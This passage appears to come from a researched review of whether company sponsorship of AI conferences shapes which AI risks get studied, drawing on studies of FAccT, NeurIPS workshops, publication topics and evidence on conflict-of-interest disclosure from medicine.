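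Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, whose rivals would have to adopt tests it already runs, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different commercial motive: a race to spend billions on ever larger models may be a poor sales pitch.

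Amodei describes another benefit, writing that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A company with that reputation has a good reason to sponsor safety meetings and to welcome discussion of the practices it is known for.

People can honestly fear a danger and still favour the remedies that suit them, so the sincere and self-interested readings are compatible. For a conference, the choice of remedy may matter more than the motive. Amodei's five principles do not include legal liability for harm. Karpf, citing Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, says the commission could already do much more to hold the industry liable. Curi reports that a bill proposed by Anthropic defined a catastrophic AI incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths. Laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by the number of deaths.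 A series of wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition would not count under such a definition, however long it went on.

Even a sincere sponsor could therefore shift an agenda towards loss of control and away from liability, but this doesn't show that any sponsor has done so. The statements show what leaders say in public, but if recruiters decide which conferences a company sponsors, they may not care about either topic.

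### Differences between medicine and AI

The most obvious difference is that researchers at an AI conference do not prescribe anything. When a doctor prescribes a sponsor's drug, only that company profits. If sponsorship makes the debate about AI regulation more favorable to AI companies, the sponsor's rivals also benefit without paying. Each company therefore has less reason to spend money to influence the agenda, which fits the view that most sponsors are there to recruit. The studies of prescribing are so of little use for understanding AI conferences. The tobacco and Coca-Cola cases are more relevant because those companies also wanted to influence policy.

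Peer review gives AI conferences a safeguard that the tobacco symposia lacked. At the main AI conferences, reviewers usually judge papers without seeing the authors' names, so they can't openly favour a sponsor's employees. But they can see that a paper criticises a company, and some may work for one. Of the 82 reviewers whom Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify in social media research, about 30% had recent industry ties. Blind review also doesn't affect which papers people submit, and it doesn't cover keynotes and panels. Coca-Cola gained its influence through sponsored sessions and a choice of keynote speaker, which reviewers of ordinary papers would not have seen.

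Competition between sponsors might also help. The two courses Bowman studied leaned towards different drugs because they had different sponsors, and the biases might have cancelled out if both companies had sponsored both courses. AI companies disagree about some risks. A company that releases its models for anyone to download would presumably dislike a session on the dangers of doing so, while a company that keeps its models private might welcome it. But competition would not correct biases that come from interests all the sponsors share. Three competing tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research together. AI developers probably have a similar shared interest in limiting their liability.

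These differences weaken the inference from medicine to AI companies, but none of them blocks it completely. They weaken it most for peer-reviewed papers, and least for invited talks, panels and a sponsor's choice of which conferences to support.

### Jobs and access to models

AI companies have other ways to influence research that drug companies mostly lack, and sponsorship may be one of the smaller ones. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, which is more than the $260,000 FAccT received from all its company sponsors in 2022. Spending is only a rough guide to influence, since most of a researcher's salary pays for work unrelated to conferences. But the researcher may submit papers, review other people's and give talks, while a sponsor gets a logo and some free registrations.

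Companies also support academics directly. According to Jaźwińska's CITP article, 84% of computer science professors receive some industry funding. Companies' own papers also get a great deal of attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that generative AI papers from corporate laboratories averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. After adjusting for topic, it found that corporate papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Some of that advantage surely comes from good researchers with large budgets, but it would still affect which questions other people take up, even without sponsorship.

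Academics depend on companies' models as well as their money. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022. Of these, 44 had at least one author from industry, but 87 used a pre-trained model, one that someone else has already trained on a large body of data. Companies had made nearly all of those models. Aitken and colleagues stress that this dependence does not prove capture, which would require evidence of intent or a comparison with a world without it. Many of the models were also free to download, and a company can't easily take back a model that researchers already have.

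A company has more control over researchers when it can refuse or withdraw their access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which academics needed Meta's approval for every experiment they proposed. The observer appointed to oversee it called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a later project, four laboratories are to receive data about teenage users but may not ask what specific content those teenagers saw, so they could do excellent work without learning whether that content caused harm. For years, social media companies gave researchers far more information about what users posted than about how the platforms chose what to show users. This could explain why so much research blames users, even if no company paid for a study.

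The same problem could affect the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies. He names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. Karpf quotes another critic's view that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf also suspects that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply to join them. Legal rights of access would address the objection about authority, but evaluators might still hope to be hired by Anthropic.

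Researchers have mixed views of industry research. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, several participants doubted its rigour and neutrality. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, thought it "very problematic" that everyone assumes AI laboratories have the best scientists and so must know what they are talking about. The manager's organisation responds by funding student fellowships at universities. But the study also emphasises the value of the companies' data and talent, and another participant suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academia.

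*A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) gives the fullest account of how academics handle industry influence. It draws on interviews with 90 members of six university research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia, conducted between May 2022 and March 2023. Some participants had changed their research agendas to match what industry wanted. Others kept their agendas but described the work differently, or argued for a broader definition of AI that would include it. One said that humanities researchers were rebranding themselves as experts in AI ethics because funding was available there. Another had chosen fundable topics over personal interests and would otherwise "look more like a traditional humanities scholar".

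These interviews are good evidence that academics adapt, but they don't show how often, because Berman and colleagues recruited some participants through others, and all of the participants had already joined a network with AI in its name. Measuring agendas by titles and abstracts will also overstate how much they have shifted if researchers relabel the same work in words that industry likes.

Much of the pressure to work with companies came from public bodies. Universities and national research funders rewarded academics for these partnerships, and insecure jobs made the partnerships more valuable. Several participants saw the main risk as industry losing interest in their research. A conference that gave up its company sponsors would still receive papers from academics under this pressure, so comparing it with sponsored conferences would show only part of industry's influence.

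## What has been observed at AI conferences and in AI safety research

As of December 2026, apparently no published study sorts AI conference programmes by topic and compares them by sponsor. Wang mapped the sponsors but not what the conferences discussed. The closest evidence concerns the people who organised ethics workshops at NeurIPS and the companies involved in FAccT. Researchers have also classified thousands of papers by topic, but they grouped them by the authors' employers or co-authors, not by conference sponsor.

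### Ethics workshops at NeurIPS

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' dealings with universities to those of the tobacco industry. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which tobacco companies secretly recruited sympathetic scientists. For each NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019, they looked up the organisers' present and past employers online. All but one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of 14 large technology companies. The exception was a 2018 workshop on AI in finance, which featured four heads of AI at big banks.

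That sounds more damning than it is, because a workshop usually has several organisers. Suppose that 40% of the people who might run a workshop have worked for one of the companies, and that each workshop picks five organisers at random. The chance that at least one of them has a company tie is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92,

so 92% of workshops would have a company-affiliated organiser even if the companies had made no effort to get involved. Abdalla and Abdalla don't report how many ethics workshops there were, or how many workshops on other subjects had such an organiser. Company staff may have been just as common at workshops on robotics.

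They also didn't measure what people discussed at the workshops. Their best example of a possible effect on content is a workshop Google researchers organised on federated learning, a way to train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. It dealt more with keeping data safe from intruders than with privacy as a human right, a framing of risk that would suit Google. But federated learning is a technique for protecting data, so a workshop on it would probably have concentrated on data protection whoever ran it.

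Abdalla and Abdalla report that at least two of the 14 companies had sponsored NeurIPS at the highest tier every year since 2015, and that the number later exceeded five. Facebook was the only sponsor of a workshop on responsible and reproducible AI. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they can't show that any company meant to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, but technology companies had not faced comparable litigation.

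The project's most quoted figures concern professors' funding. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 58% had received money directly from one of the 14 companies. The same share of everyone working on AI in those departments had done so (48 out of 83), so the ethics researchers were no more likely than their colleagues to have taken company money.

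When student funding and past jobs are also counted, 84% of all the computer scientists with known funding had some tie to the companies. This is presumably the source of the 84% in Jaźwińska's article. The figure covers only 148 professors at four leading universities, and a single internship decades ago would count as a tie. Another 119 professors had published too little information to classify.

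Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI, 10 of which (59%) had an author with a past or present company tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* repeats what appears to be this result more broadly, as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

### Company involvement in FAccT

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies have captured FAccT and that this keeps people harmed by AI from confronting the firms responsible. Their main evidence is one paper the conference accepted in 2021. In it, Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the software of Pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants. Pymetrics funded the researchers, showed them its source code and limited the audit to criteria it had chosen. Four of the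 paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

The audit tested whether the software met an American guideline on discrimination in hiring, which says that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should pass. The software met the standard. Young and colleagues object that this is a very narrow idea of fairness, since software can satisfy it and still leave rejected applicants with no way to challenge the result.

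The Pymetrics audit is a good example of how company money can narrow the way a risk is framed without anyone falsifying anything. Wilson and colleagues disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit in the published paper. However, the money funded research, not a conference, and Pymetrics does not appear in the lists of FAccT sponsors for 2019 and 2021 that Young and colleagues give. Wilson sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper, which looks bad, though the reviewers did not see who wrote it.

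Young and colleagues also say that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing, but the company post they cite is dated May 2020, the year before the conference, so Pymetrics was advertising the audit before FAccT published it. Young and colleagues disclose a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

Young and colleagues have weaker evidence on sponsorship. They describe companies as FAccT's primary sponsors, but companies were six of the eleven sponsors they list for 2021 and five of the eleven for 2019, and the lists don't include amounts. At least nine members of the steering committee gave a technology firm as their affiliation. Young and colleagues did not compare FAccT's programme with that of a similar conference that took no company money.

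Some of the examples that Young and colleagues give suggest that an event can take company money and still host criticism of companies. They call a 2020 fair of home-made magazines the most successful case of FAccT featuring activists, who included a coalition against police surveillance in Los Angeles. Google's AI ethics team had rented the venue, and Young and colleagues say the fair made Google look more radical than it was. That may be true, but their objection concerns Google's reputation, and the activists were still heard. They also present the Resistance AI Workshop as a model of an inclusive meeting. It took place in 2020 at NeurIPS, which had many company sponsors, and one contribution was an illustrated parody of research that Google had sponsored.

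In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, both by hand and with software that groups papers by shared words. Fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mathematical work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. Accountability became a more common topic over the four years.

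A company that prefers risks with a technical fix would like most of this, except the growth of accountability. But FAccT had company sponsors in all four years, so there is no unsponsored year to compare them with. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people connected with the conference, and some of the 60 who replied were worried about its ties to industry. The response rate of 6.5% is too low to tell how widespread this concern was.

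### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of the AI risks that company and university researchers write about. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classified the papers in five steps:

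1. They searched a research database for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", and added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.
2. They kept those with at least one of 23 keywords, such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment". This removed about half.
3. A language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
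4. A language model then put each of these into one of eight categories, based on its title and abstract.
5. They divided the credit for each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

After the adjustment for authorship, safety accounted for a larger share of company papers (about a sixth) than of university papers (about an eighth). Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which takes place before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

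The categories are rough. Each paper could have only one, so some papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) were placed under alignment, although Strauss and colleagues regard sycophancy as a risk of models in use. They also don't report checking the language model's classifications against those of human coders.

Their best-known result comes from a separate keyword search for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578), adjusted for authorship. These totals include all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 on safety. Both shares are small, and they differ by less than two percentage points.

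| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
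| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

Most of the gap comes from medicine and finance. Without those two rows, the totals would be about 3.4% for companies and 3.7% for universities. Only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the finance papers counted as safety research, so many may just have applied a language model to those fields. Universities also have medical schools and business schools, which is reason enough for them to publish more on both.

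The companies' reluctance is hard to see in the other subjects. Relative to total output, they published about as much as universities on auditing, persuasion and copyright, which are some of the most awkward subjects for them. By the same measure, they published twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. That difference would make commercial sense, since invented facts make a product less useful to the customer, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the company share for misinformation is based on eight papers.

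Strauss and colleagues looked at who employed researchers, not who sponsored conferences, and those employees would probably have written much the same papers without conference sponsorship. Strauss and colleagues also couldn't measure what companies know but don't publish, and they note that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

An older study, Hagendorff and Meding's *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), found even less difference. It searched 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR between 2015 and 2019 for words about social impact, such as "privacy", "security" and "ethic". The share of papers with such words differed by only 3.1 percentage points between companies and universities, and the share rose by about that much every year. The test was crude because the search included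 bibliographies, so a purely technical paper would count if it cited one article on privacy. The search also counted papers that treat fairness as a formula the same way as papers that treat it as a matter of law.

### Risks that almost nobody studies

Companies and universities can both neglect the same risk. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR (another large machine learning conference) and the main conferences on language processing. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. None dealt with deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. The technical documents that AI companies publish about their models also contained little about these risks. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on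 addiction from either companies or universities.

These harms come from a product's normal use, and a company that profits from heavy use has little reason to publicise them. A critic of sponsorship would therefore expect their absence from conferences with many company sponsors. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard found similar trends at FAccT, which has company sponsors too but is much more open to critical work. A keyword search may also miss papers that describe the problem in other words.

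Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect:

- Companies put legal requirements first, and the law already covers risks such as discrimination.
- They also want users to trust their products and feel comfortable with them, which favours work on errors and offensive content.
- Researchers can recognise a violent image immediately, whereas they would have to follow a person for a long time to see deskilling.
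- Academics need to publish, so they choose problems on which they expect quick progress.
- Industry leads the field, and academics follow it.

They acknowledge that this list relies heavily on their own perception. Only some of the reasons involve companies' interests, and none depends on sponsorship. Nutrition research had a similar gap, since hardly anyone ran trials of whole diets, regardless of who funded the research.

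### Safety and ethics as separate communities

A sponsor's choice of which conference to fund matters more if different communities study different risks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. In their paper, safety covers problems such as deceptive models and existential risk, and ethics covers present harms such as discrimination.

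The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442, of which 2,874 were about safety, 2,959 about ethics and 609 about both. They checked 120 of the language model's decisions by hand and agreed with more than 90% of them. They then looked at who had co-written papers, leaving out authors with only one paper.

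The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, those shares imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations within a group, which matches the reported 83.1%. The calculation therefore leaves out authors whose papers contained keywords from both lists, who make up 51% of the authors in the network.

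Safety and ethics researchers collaborate within their own group more often than chance would predict. If they had chosen collaborators at random, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a group. But this finding covers only the half of the network whose work clearly belongs to either safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. However, when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 53%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from a few people writing papers with many others, rather than from a split between safety and ethics.

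They attribute the divide partly to separate "funding streams", but collected no data on funding. The divide could also arise because researchers tend to write papers with people who share their interests and training.

The three specialist conferences in the study's sample, including FAccT and AIES, published only 23% of the 6,442 papers. The rest appeared at large general conferences, where one sponsor's money is a much smaller share of the funding. Even if sponsors strongly influenced FAccT, their effect on the field's published research could be modest.

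### Other explanations for the choice of topics

Researchers' expertise probably explains much of the emphasis on technical risks. In Laufer and colleagues' survey, 75% of respondents had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts (some had both). People trained in machine learning will tend to study what they can measure in a model. *Studying People to Study AI* points out that research on human participants costs more and needs ethical approval, which can deter technical researchers who have never applied for it. Technical researchers would therefore favour technical questions even at a conference without sponsors.

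Companies may still influence which experts thrive. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. This concentration is consistent with industrial selection, but companies may also just prefer to work with the most successful researchers.

Data access is a better explanation for the universities' choices than for the companies'. To study whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, a researcher would want records of real conversations over months, which companies have and universities generally don't. If access were the main obstacle, companies should publish far more than universities on how people use AI, but they do so only on accuracy. Strauss and colleagues think the companies are afraid of lawsuits, since a detailed record of a product's failures would help anyone who sued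 over them. The companies may also do such research without publishing it. Either explanation would involve the companies' interests but not sponsorship.

Changes in research fashion can shift conference topics faster than any sponsor is likely to. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that generative AI's share of papers at the large conferences rose from about 15% in 2022 to about 50% in 2025, while AI safety's share rose from 9% to 12%.

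Companies may influence which research topics become popular. Hagendorff and Meding looked at two topics that were gaining popularity between 2015 and 2019, reinforcement learning and adversarial methods, and found that universities lagged about two years behind companies. Academics may have been following the companies, or companies may have had the computers and staff to take up promising ideas sooner, in which case universities would have reached the same topics on their own.

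Finally, other funders have priorities too. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the companies' focus on alignment on a philosophy of existential risk, which they say also spread to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the books they trace it to, came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Roytburg and Miller emphasise the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing existential risk as a moral priority. People with these beliefs have founded companies, made grants and organised conferences. A company and a conference could therefore focus on the same risks without either influencing the other.

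Neither study measured how much philanthropic money went to each risk. *Studying People to Study AI* gives two examples of grant programmes that mainly supported technical safety research, one from OpenAI and one from the British government's AI Security Institute, so companies are not the only funders with this preference. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, public and non-profit funders supported 51% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, about five times as many as the large technology companies did. Their priorities could therefore have more influence than the companies' on which papers a conference receives.

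## What disclosure of funding has and has not changed

People who attend an AI conference can usually find out which companies sponsored it, but seldom how much each one paid. Supporters of fuller disclosure expect it to make audiences discount what they hear, lead people to turn down money they wouldn't want to admit taking, and give researchers data on what the money does. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and medicine, and it is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

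### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether people discount advice once they know it is biased. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Each session covered six jars.

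Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Some of these conflicted advisers had their pay arrangement disclosed to the estimator in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. The rest kept their conflict hidden. The full results are in Cain's doctoral dissertation.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
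|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when they had to disclose their conflict. Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned (moral licensing), or they may inflate their suggestions because they expect the listener to discount them (strategic exaggeration). Estimators did not discount the suggestions enough to offset the added exaggeration. With disclosure, suggestions rose by $4.00, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only $2.47,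 an increase that could be due to chance.

The jars in the experiment held $18.16 on average, and people tended to undervalue them. The average guess after disclosure was therefore almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. Estimators who discounted the advice more heavily would often have made their guesses less accurate. Cain acknowledged this problem and ran another experiment with house prices, in which participants had better information and stayed in the same pairs for several rounds. Disclosure had similar effects on what each side earned.

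People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion was random, and others that it came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

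### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Later experiments found that disclosure could reduce bias, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three examples. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when audiences got feedback and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found the same when audiences could punish bad advice, as did Sah in medical settings, where professional norms put patients first.

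Cain and Banker reply that the advisers in these experiments were often lying outright. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many advisers reported a number outside it. Feedback then exposed them. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to conferences. A speaker who presents discrimination as a technical fault isn't lying, and no later feedback will reveal the correct framing. Reputation may not be enough either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and they still warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

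Disclosure worked much better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In an experiment by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. Advisers who could not refuse the conflict overstated the number by 29 dots on average when they could hide it and by 92 when they had to disclose it. Among other advisers, who could choose how they were paid, 63% accepted the conflict when they could keep their choice secret, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. For this group, disclosure reduced the average overstatement from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of correct guesses from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with university alumni, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16% with it.

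Speakers at a sponsored conference are more like the advisers who had no choice, because the organisers accepted the sponsor. The organisers did have a choice, so disclosure might affect their behaviour more than the speakers'. Neither comparison is close, since conference sponsors don't usually pay speakers according to what the audience comes to believe.

*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who trusted advice less after a disclosure could still feel more pressure to follow it, to satisfy the adviser's interests. This is a real worry in a doctor's surgery, but it probably matters less at conferences, where people in the audience can ignore the speaker without anyone noticing.

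A more basic problem is that audiences may hardly see the disclosure. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites a finding that medical speakers showed their conflict-of-interest slides for a median of two seconds, and that fewer than a third discussed the conflict. Sponsors' names are much more prominent, but displaying them also advertises the sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that FAccT's spoken thanks to sponsors inform the audience but also give the sponsors "sought-after attention."

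### Payment laws and prescribing

If people avoid conflicts of interest they would have to disclose, laws that require drug companies' payments to be published should discourage doctors from accepting them. In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring companies to report each payment of $50 or more, with the recipient's name. Two studies that compared prescribing in Massachusetts with prescribing in other states both found that the law reduced prescribing, but their estimates of the reduction differed greatly.

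Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied 5,730 physicians in five states over four years. They found that prescriptions for brand-name drugs fell significantly in Massachusetts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* puts the fall at about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, among doctors at the state's medical schools.

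Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared physicians in counties on either side of a state border. They found that prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020).

The two studies covered different doctors and drugs, but that hardly seems enough to explain a tenfold difference. Sriram told Guest (2017), in *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, that the team was "initially concerned about the size of these effects". Similar results across drug classes and comparison groups reassured them.

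One reason to doubt the larger figures is that prescriptions for generic drugs also fell, even though their makers don't usually pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors had become more careful about overprescribing in general. Something unrelated to disclosure might instead have reduced all prescriptions in the data, which came from a single large insurer.

An earlier version of the study, which Guest describes, gives figures for both kinds of drug. Branded statins fell by 48–59% and generic statins by 38–46%. At the midpoints of those ranges, prescriptions were at 46.5% and 58% of the levels expected without the law. If whatever reduced generics had reduced branded drugs in the same proportion, the additional fall in branded statins would be

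1 − 0.465 / 0.58 ≈ 0.20,

or 20%. That is a more believable effect of publishing payments, though still about five times the 4% figure.

Accounts also differ on which doctors responded. In their published summary, Chao and Larkin attribute the fall to doctors who had prescribed a lot of branded drugs before the law. UCLA Anderson Review's headline describes high prescribers as unaffected, but the article gives a smaller number of drugs, so it probably describes an earlier version of the study. The article says more specifically that the doctors who received the most money did not change their prescribing. Both findings could be true if many heavy prescribers took little money.

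Disclosure may not account for the whole effect in either study, because the Massachusetts law also banned gifts. Chao and Larkin detected a change before the state released any payment data, and suggest that some doctors had acted early to avoid appearing biased. That explanation fits Sah and Loewenstein's experiments well, but a gift ban would also have an effect before any data came out. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) cites a study by King and Bearman, which found that gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

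### Payment laws and payments

Cheng and colleagues credit the Massachusetts law with a 44% cut in companies' spending on doctors' travel and call the effects of laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia negligible. The 44% is an indirect estimate. After a federal law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, introduced national reporting in 2013, travel payments fell 44% further in Maryland, which had no earlier disclosure law, than in Massachusetts. They infer that the Massachusetts law had already reduced payments there.

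The same calculation gives 51% for Minnesota and 46% for Maine. Neither result was statistically significant, but each comparison covered only two states over four years, so these results are weak evidence that the other states' laws did nothing.

The results also depend heavily on which states are used for comparison. An earlier study, *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024), compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states instead of Maryland. It found that national reporting reduced the number of doctors who received meals but had no significant effect on travel payments. For Massachusetts, the later study found an effect on travel payments but none on meals.

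Disclosure seems least likely to deter doctors who earn a lot from companies. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that popular doctors and heavy prescribers continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure. Lexchin cites a study of 2014 to 2018 in which payments fell for doctors who received less than $50,000 a year but held steady or rose for those who received more. If AI conferences work the same way, disclosure would be more likely to discourage minor sponsors than top-tier ones.

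The largest recent study of prescribing found that disclosure had almost no effect. In 2021 the federal disclosure law began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other prescribers. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1.25 million clinicians to compare this group with physicians, whom the law already covered. The share of generics among the newly covered group's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the physicians' share did, or about one prescription in 430. Generics already made up about 85% of the group's prescriptions, which left less room for an increase. The newly covered clinicians also received much less money from companies than physicians did.

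Lexchin reports that the American Academy of Ophthalmology tightened the disclosure requirements for its annual meeting between 2008 and 2015, and that the share of participants who reported at least one financial tie rose. Lexchin suggests that disclosure may have made doctors more comfortable with such ties. However, stricter rules also reveal existing ties, so the share could have risen even if nobody had formed a new one.

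The national payment data are of little use for studying sponsored courses. Pink Sheet's *CME Funding Not Reportable Under Sunshine Law, But Bias Debate Continues* explains that regulators exempted company funding for continuing medical education if the company neither selected nor directly paid the speaker. That arrangement closely resembles ordinary conference sponsorship, in which the company pays the organisers, who choose the speakers.

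### Australia's event reports

Australia's disclosure rules focused on sponsored events rather than payments to individual doctors. In 2007 a competition tribunal approved the drug industry's code of conduct on condition that the industry association publish details of every event its members sponsored for health professionals. Companies had to describe each event and report its venue, its cost and the kinds of professionals who attended.

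Robertson, Moynihan and colleagues (2009), in *Mandatory Disclosure of Pharmaceutical Industry-Funded Events for Health Professionals*, analysed the first six months of reports. They counted 14,649 events, which cost A$31 million, including A$17 million for hospitality. Hospitality averaged A$12 a head in hospitals and A$71 in restaurants, and it exceeded A$500 a head at only 74 events. The main finding was the number of events, which investigations of individual extravagant trips could not have revealed.

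The reports also showed researchers roughly which topics sponsored events covered. Heart disease, diabetes, cancer and psychiatry were the most common, and topics often matched the products the sponsor sold. Only 4% of the descriptions mentioned a specific drug, so a search for drug names would have missed most of this pattern. But the reports did not cover events without sponsors, where heart disease and cancer would also be common topics.

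The companies did not have to report who the speakers were, what financial ties the speakers had, or who chose the speakers and content. Robertson and colleagues conclude that companies probably influenced the content of most events, apparently because the companies disclaimed responsibility for it at only 9% of events. This inference is weak because a company that was not asked who chose the topic might not have mentioned it. The researchers wanted future reports to include the missing details. They also wanted a searchable format, because they had had to convert the published documents into spreadsheets themselves.

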